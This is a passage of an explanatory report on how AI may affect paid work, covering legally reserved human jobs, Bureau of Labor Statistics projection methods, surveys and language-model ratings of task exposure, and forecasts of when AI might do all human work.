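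The amount of work a rule protects also depends on which task it reserves. Suppose a court accepts foreign documents only with a human translator's certificate. If she has to translate them herself, she does 2,500 words a day. If she may check a machine's draft instead, she does 15,000, and the court needs a sixth as many translators. If she only has to sign the same certificate, the court needs hardly any. Childcare is different because the reserved task is most of the job, and one person can look after only a few small children at a time.

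Legally reserved work can pay more than work that people keep only through comparative advantage. In Restrepo's model, nobody earns more than the cost of the compute that could replace them. If the law forbids the replacement, that limit no longer applies, and pay depends on how much customers or taxpayers will spend on the service and how many people hold the licence. A small number of certified translators could earn a lot, especially if they controlled entry to their profession.

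### When the machine became cheaper

Older rules reserving work for people have mostly given way once employers could save a lot without them. Diesel locomotives had no fire to stoke, but union agreements kept firemen on American trains for decades, partly on grounds of safety. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let the railways phase out about nine in ten firemen's jobs on freight and yard engines. Oregon banned self-service petrol in 1951 and gave up most of the ban in 2023, though stations must still staff half their pumps. New Jersey has kept its ban since 1949, which shows that a reservation can last long if voters like it and it costs each of them little.

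Rules against self-service petrol protected jobs and safety, and hardly anyone thought it immoral for drivers to fill their own tanks. Torah scrolls are a closer parallel to work reserved for people on moral grounds. Jewish law requires a trained scribe to handwrite any scroll that a synagogue reads from. Printing put most other copyists out of work from the fifteenth century onwards, but it did not displace these scribes. In 2014 a robot at the Jewish Museum in Berlin wrote out a Torah in about three months, but no synagogue could use the scroll.

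The congregations that pay for Torah scrolls believe in the rule that a scribe must write them by hand, whereas the railways paid for firemen they did not want. A scroll takes a scribe about a year to write and can serve a congregation for generations, so the rule has preserved the craft but employs very few people.

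## Official projections and expert judgement

Every year the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects employment ten years ahead in about 800 occupations, so a student choosing a career can look up a particular one. AI researchers instead forecast the year in which machines will be able to do the work. In other studies, workers, AI experts or language models judge tasks one at a time.

### From population to occupations

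*Employment Projections*, a chapter of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' handbook of methods, describes how the Bureau projects employment in six steps. The Bureau starts with the Census Bureau's population projections and estimates what share of each age, sex and ethnic group will work or look for work. It then uses a commercial model of the economy to project GDP from this labour force. Next, it estimates what households, firms and governments will buy, how much each industry has to produce to supply them, and how many workers each industry will need. Finally, analysts divide each industry's jobs among occupations.

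New technology can change the result at either of the last two steps, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections Frequently Asked Questions*.

Suppose an insurance industry employs 100,000 people, including 10,000 claims adjusters. If output grows by 21 per cent over the decade and output per worker by 10 per cent, the industry will need 110,000 people. If analysts think AI will cut adjusters' share of jobs from 10 to 9 per cent, they project 9,900 adjusters instead of 11,000. Shares have to add up to 100 per cent, so the other 1,100 jobs go to other occupations unless the analysts also lower the industry's total employment.

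The industry totals have to match the full employment that the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes for the final year. In *Employment Projections* (2026), the news release for its latest projections, the Bureau explains that faster productivity growth would not change its employment figures if it were the same in every industry. Uneven growth would change them, but the Bureau has no data on which industries would gain most, so it assumes that technology will progress at its historical pace. It warns that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than that.

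### How the Bureau allows for AI

The Bureau of Labor Statistics has used AI exposure scores to choose which occupations to study, first Felten's and later those of Eloundou's team, according to its *BLS approach to generative AI's impact on employment projections*. Its analysts then read research and interview specialists. They adjust a projection only if they find convincing evidence of a change, according to the Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*.

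*Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) describes how this caution worked with two earlier technologies. In the early 2000s the Bureau expected digital cameras to displace film processing workers, although the employment data did not yet show a decline, and it projected that their jobs would fall by 23.6 per cent between 2004 and 2014. In the 2010s it made no allowance for driverless trucks because it expected regulation and safety concerns to delay them. Both judgements were right about the direction, but film processing lost 67 per cent of its jobs between 2004 and 2014, so the Bureau had projected only about a third of the fall.

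Machovec and colleagues studied how AI might affect occupations in computing, law, finance and engineering, using information available to the Bureau in June 2024. They weighed AI's likely effect on productivity against growth in demand. They projected that by 2033 employment would fall 4.4 per cent for claims adjusters, because AI can estimate damage from photographs, and rise 17.9 per cent for software developers, because firms would want more software.

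The forecast for personal financial advisers depends on customers' preferences. Automated services already compete with them, but the Bureau projected growth of 17.1 per cent, partly because older people have more complicated finances and trust automated advice less. In a survey it relied on, only 5.9 per cent of people who used such services were in their sixties or older. But most users were in their twenties, thirties or forties, and the oldest of that group will be nearly 60 by 2033. If they keep using automated services, older people's preference for human advisers will fade.

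A year later the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that employment of financial advisers would grow by only 9.6 per cent. Machovec and colleagues had expected AI to create more demand for database administrators than it removed, but in its next projections the Bureau expected their share of employment to shrink as software automated their tasks.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics expected AI to reduce demand for interpreters and translators, but still projected that the occupation would gain 1,300 jobs between 2024 and 2034. By 2025 the occupation had lost 1,400 jobs. One year's change in a small occupation may be noise, but the Bureau's 2019 projections for translators were also too optimistic.

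### Two sets of projections a year apart

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its newest projections, for 2025 to 2035, on 27 August 2026. The table compares them with the previous set, using the group figures in the Bureau's overview of the older set and its release of the newer one.

| Occupational group | Projected change, 2024–34 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare support | +12.4% | +13.3% |
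| Computer and mathematical | +10.1% | +7.3% |
| Legal | +2.7% | +2.9% |
| Arts, design, entertainment, sports and media | +2.8% | +1.5% |
| Sales | −2.0% | −1.4% |
| Office and administrative support | −3.9% | −4.0% |
| All occupations | +3.1% | +3.5% |

Office and administrative work loses the most jobs in both sets of projections, 761,900 in the older and 752,100 in the newer. That is a fall of about 0.4 per cent a year, and ordinary retirement alone could reduce the workforce several times as fast. The cut in growth for computer and mathematical jobs is the largest revision to any of the 22 groups. Otherwise, the projections hardly changed after a year of rapid progress in AI, as expected from a method that assumes technology will keep to its historical pace.

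With the new projections, the Bureau of Labor Statistics also published a rating of each occupation's exposure to AI, from low to very high. According to its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026), the ratings only rank occupations against one another and rely partly on studies of what AI could do in 2023 or earlier. Financial advisers and customer service representatives both rate very high, although the 2024–34 projections had adviser jobs growing by 9.6 per cent and customer service jobs shrinking by 5.5 per cent.

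### What workers and AI experts think of each task

For *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) at Stanford collected judgements on 844 O\*NET tasks that people do on a computer. Between January and May 2025, 1,500 workers in 104 occupations rated tasks from their own jobs, and 52 AI researchers and practitioners rated how well current AI agents could do them.

After a short recorded interview about their jobs, the workers considered whether they enjoyed each task and whether they feared losing their job. They then rated from 1 to 5 how much they would want AI to do the task if it could do all of it. The average rating was above 3 ("moderately") for 46.1 per cent of tasks, but it reached 4 for only 7 per cent. In arts, design and media, 17.1 per cent of tasks scored above 3. The workers' ratings were only weakly correlated with what the experts thought possible (rank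 correlation 0.17).

A second scale measured how much human involvement a task needs, from 1 (none) to 5 (continuous). Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5 per cent of tasks. The experts mostly chose level 1 for 16 occupations, including computer programmers, proofreaders and travel agents, and mostly chose level 5 only for mathematicians and aerospace engineers. Editors were the only occupation whose workers mostly chose level 5.

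Shao and colleagues interpret workers' answers on this scale as how much involvement they want, but the question asked how much collaboration the task would need. An editor who answers 5 may be describing the limits of the software, expressing a wish or defending her job. The answers also come from the workers who would lose the work, not from the employers and customers who decide whether to pay for it.

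The experts' ratings describe the AI of early 2025 and quickly became outdated. Less than a year and a half later, the Fields medallists who objected to AI companies' use of mathematics accepted that machines could solve major open problems. Even in 2025, the experts agreed only moderately with one another, at 0.54 for capability and 0.51 for involvement on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

The interviews contain some evidence about preferences for human work. When asked how they imagined using AI, 28 per cent of workers expressed fear, concern or dislike. The most common objection among these workers, raised by 45 per cent, was doubt that AI was accurate or reliable, which better machines could resolve. A smaller group, 16.3 per cent of these workers or about one in twenty of everyone asked, mentioned that AI lacked human qualities.

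### Language models as judges

In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, Dominski, Boes and Lee (2026) split O\*NET's tasks into 99,157 subtasks and had three language models each rate every subtask for four generations of AI: machine learning before ChatGPT, chatbots, reasoning models and agents. The models estimated how much time AI would save, whether it could finish the subtask alone to a professional standard, and whether people keep an advantage because the work needs physical presence, interpersonal trust, institutional or legal authority, or tacit expert judgement.

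A task's exposure is the average of three percentages: the time AI could save, the share AI could complete alone, and the share on which people have no advantage. If AI could save 80 per cent of the time on a court translation and complete 60 per cent of it alone, and people had no advantage on 60 per cent of it, the task's exposure would be (80 + 60 + 60) / 3, or about 67.

Average exposure across occupations was 12 for the oldest generation of AI, then 27, 36 and 45 for the later ones. Across the four generations, exposure rose by 65 points for computer programmers and by 9 for dishwashers.

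The obvious weakness of this method is that AI is judging AI. The three models ranked tasks in much the same order, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.91, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistakes. Their exposure levels also differed, with OpenAI's model giving the highest average for the oldest generation and the lowest for agents. Across 141 occupations, the rise in exposure correlated at 0.71 with the share of workers who say they use generative AI. The older scores by Eloundou's team have a similar correlation, 0.73.

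The question about human advantage comes closest to measuring the work left to people, but it combines four advantages that may not last equally long. If the models assessed each advantage separately, as Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga did with physical and legal obstacles, a forecaster could exclude physical presence and tacit judgement and see which tasks still seemed to need a person.

Dominski and colleagues also compared their scores with the Current Population Survey. Between the first half of 2023 and the first half of 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8 per cent for each additional 12 points of exposure. Most of the fall was among young people without a degree, and most of it was in office and customer service jobs. Total employment showed no clear difference, and the same comparison for 2017 to 2022 showed no such pattern.

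This supports the payroll evidence that firms are hiring fewer beginners, although it puts less emphasis on recent graduates. Dominski and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the decline, and adjusting for remote work could shrink it by up to half. The test also uses the combined score, so it can't show whether the advantages the models attributed to people protected any jobs.

### When machines might do everything

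In November 2026, informed people still disagreed by more than a decade about when machines would be able to do all human work. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, published the earliest dates in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Its forecasters think AI will probably be able to replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

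Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who interviewed Imas, expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had expected superintelligence to take most of a decade or longer, but he explained in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote *Life after work*, is more cautious. In a debate that Patel published in late November, Erdil gave a median date of 2040 for full automation and about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029.

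Some of the disagreement arises because the forecasts are about different events. Replacing AI researchers requires no robots, while full automation presumably includes physical work such as plumbing. Erdil's median also implies a 50 per cent chance that full automation will come after 2040 or never.

Small changes in wording can move such dates by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When asked about every occupation instead of every task, the researchers gave a date of 2116, even though occupations are made of tasks. These forecasts are now old, but the gap between them is a good reason to read the exact question behind any forecast.

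Grace and colleagues told respondents to think about feasibility instead of adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The respondents' dates therefore exclude work that buyers or voters might reserve for people, which a forecast of what humans will still be paid to do would have to include.

### How to make the forecasts testable

The Bureau's projections and the short timelines do not directly contradict each other. The Bureau estimates that the United States will have about 18 million office and administrative jobs in 2035 if technology progresses as it has in the past and the economy reaches full employment. Patel and the AI Futures Project estimate when machines will have certain abilities, not how many people will have jobs afterwards. If Patel is right, the Bureau's condition will probably not hold, but the Bureau does not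 estimate how likely it is to hold.

Suppose a forecaster gives AI a 30 per cent chance of matching experts in every field by 2030. She expects only 9 million office jobs to be left in 2035 if that happens, and accepts the Bureau's figure of 18 million if it doesn't. Her average is 0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 18 = 15.3 million, but she doesn't expect that number in either case, so she should publish both figures and the 30 per cent.

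The Bureau's projections would be easier to score if it published a range around each figure, a probability that its assumptions will hold, and figures for the years before the final one, which is the only year it now projects. If office employment fell to 12 million in 2030, for example, there would be no projection for that year to compare it with. A separate estimate of AI's effect would also help. The Bureau says its projections combine all factors and can't isolate one, so a total could be accurate only because two errors canceled out.

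The timeline forecasters do give dates and probabilities, but they would have to specify how to decide whether AI beats top experts at "virtually all tasks". A simple score would then be the square of the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 65 per cent would score 0.12 if the event happened and 0.42 if it didn't, and a forecast of 35 per cent would score the reverse. One event isn't enough to distinguish skill from luck, so forecasters would need to answer many such questions.

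Employment is easier to check than AI's abilities. Forecasters could state the probability that fewer than 70 per cent of Americans aged 25 to 54 will have a job in 2035, compared with about 80 per cent in recent years. They could give one answer assuming that AI has matched experts in every field by 2030 and another assuming that it hasn't. Only the answer whose assumption turned out to be true could be checked, but the pair would connect forecasts about AI to forecasts about paid work.
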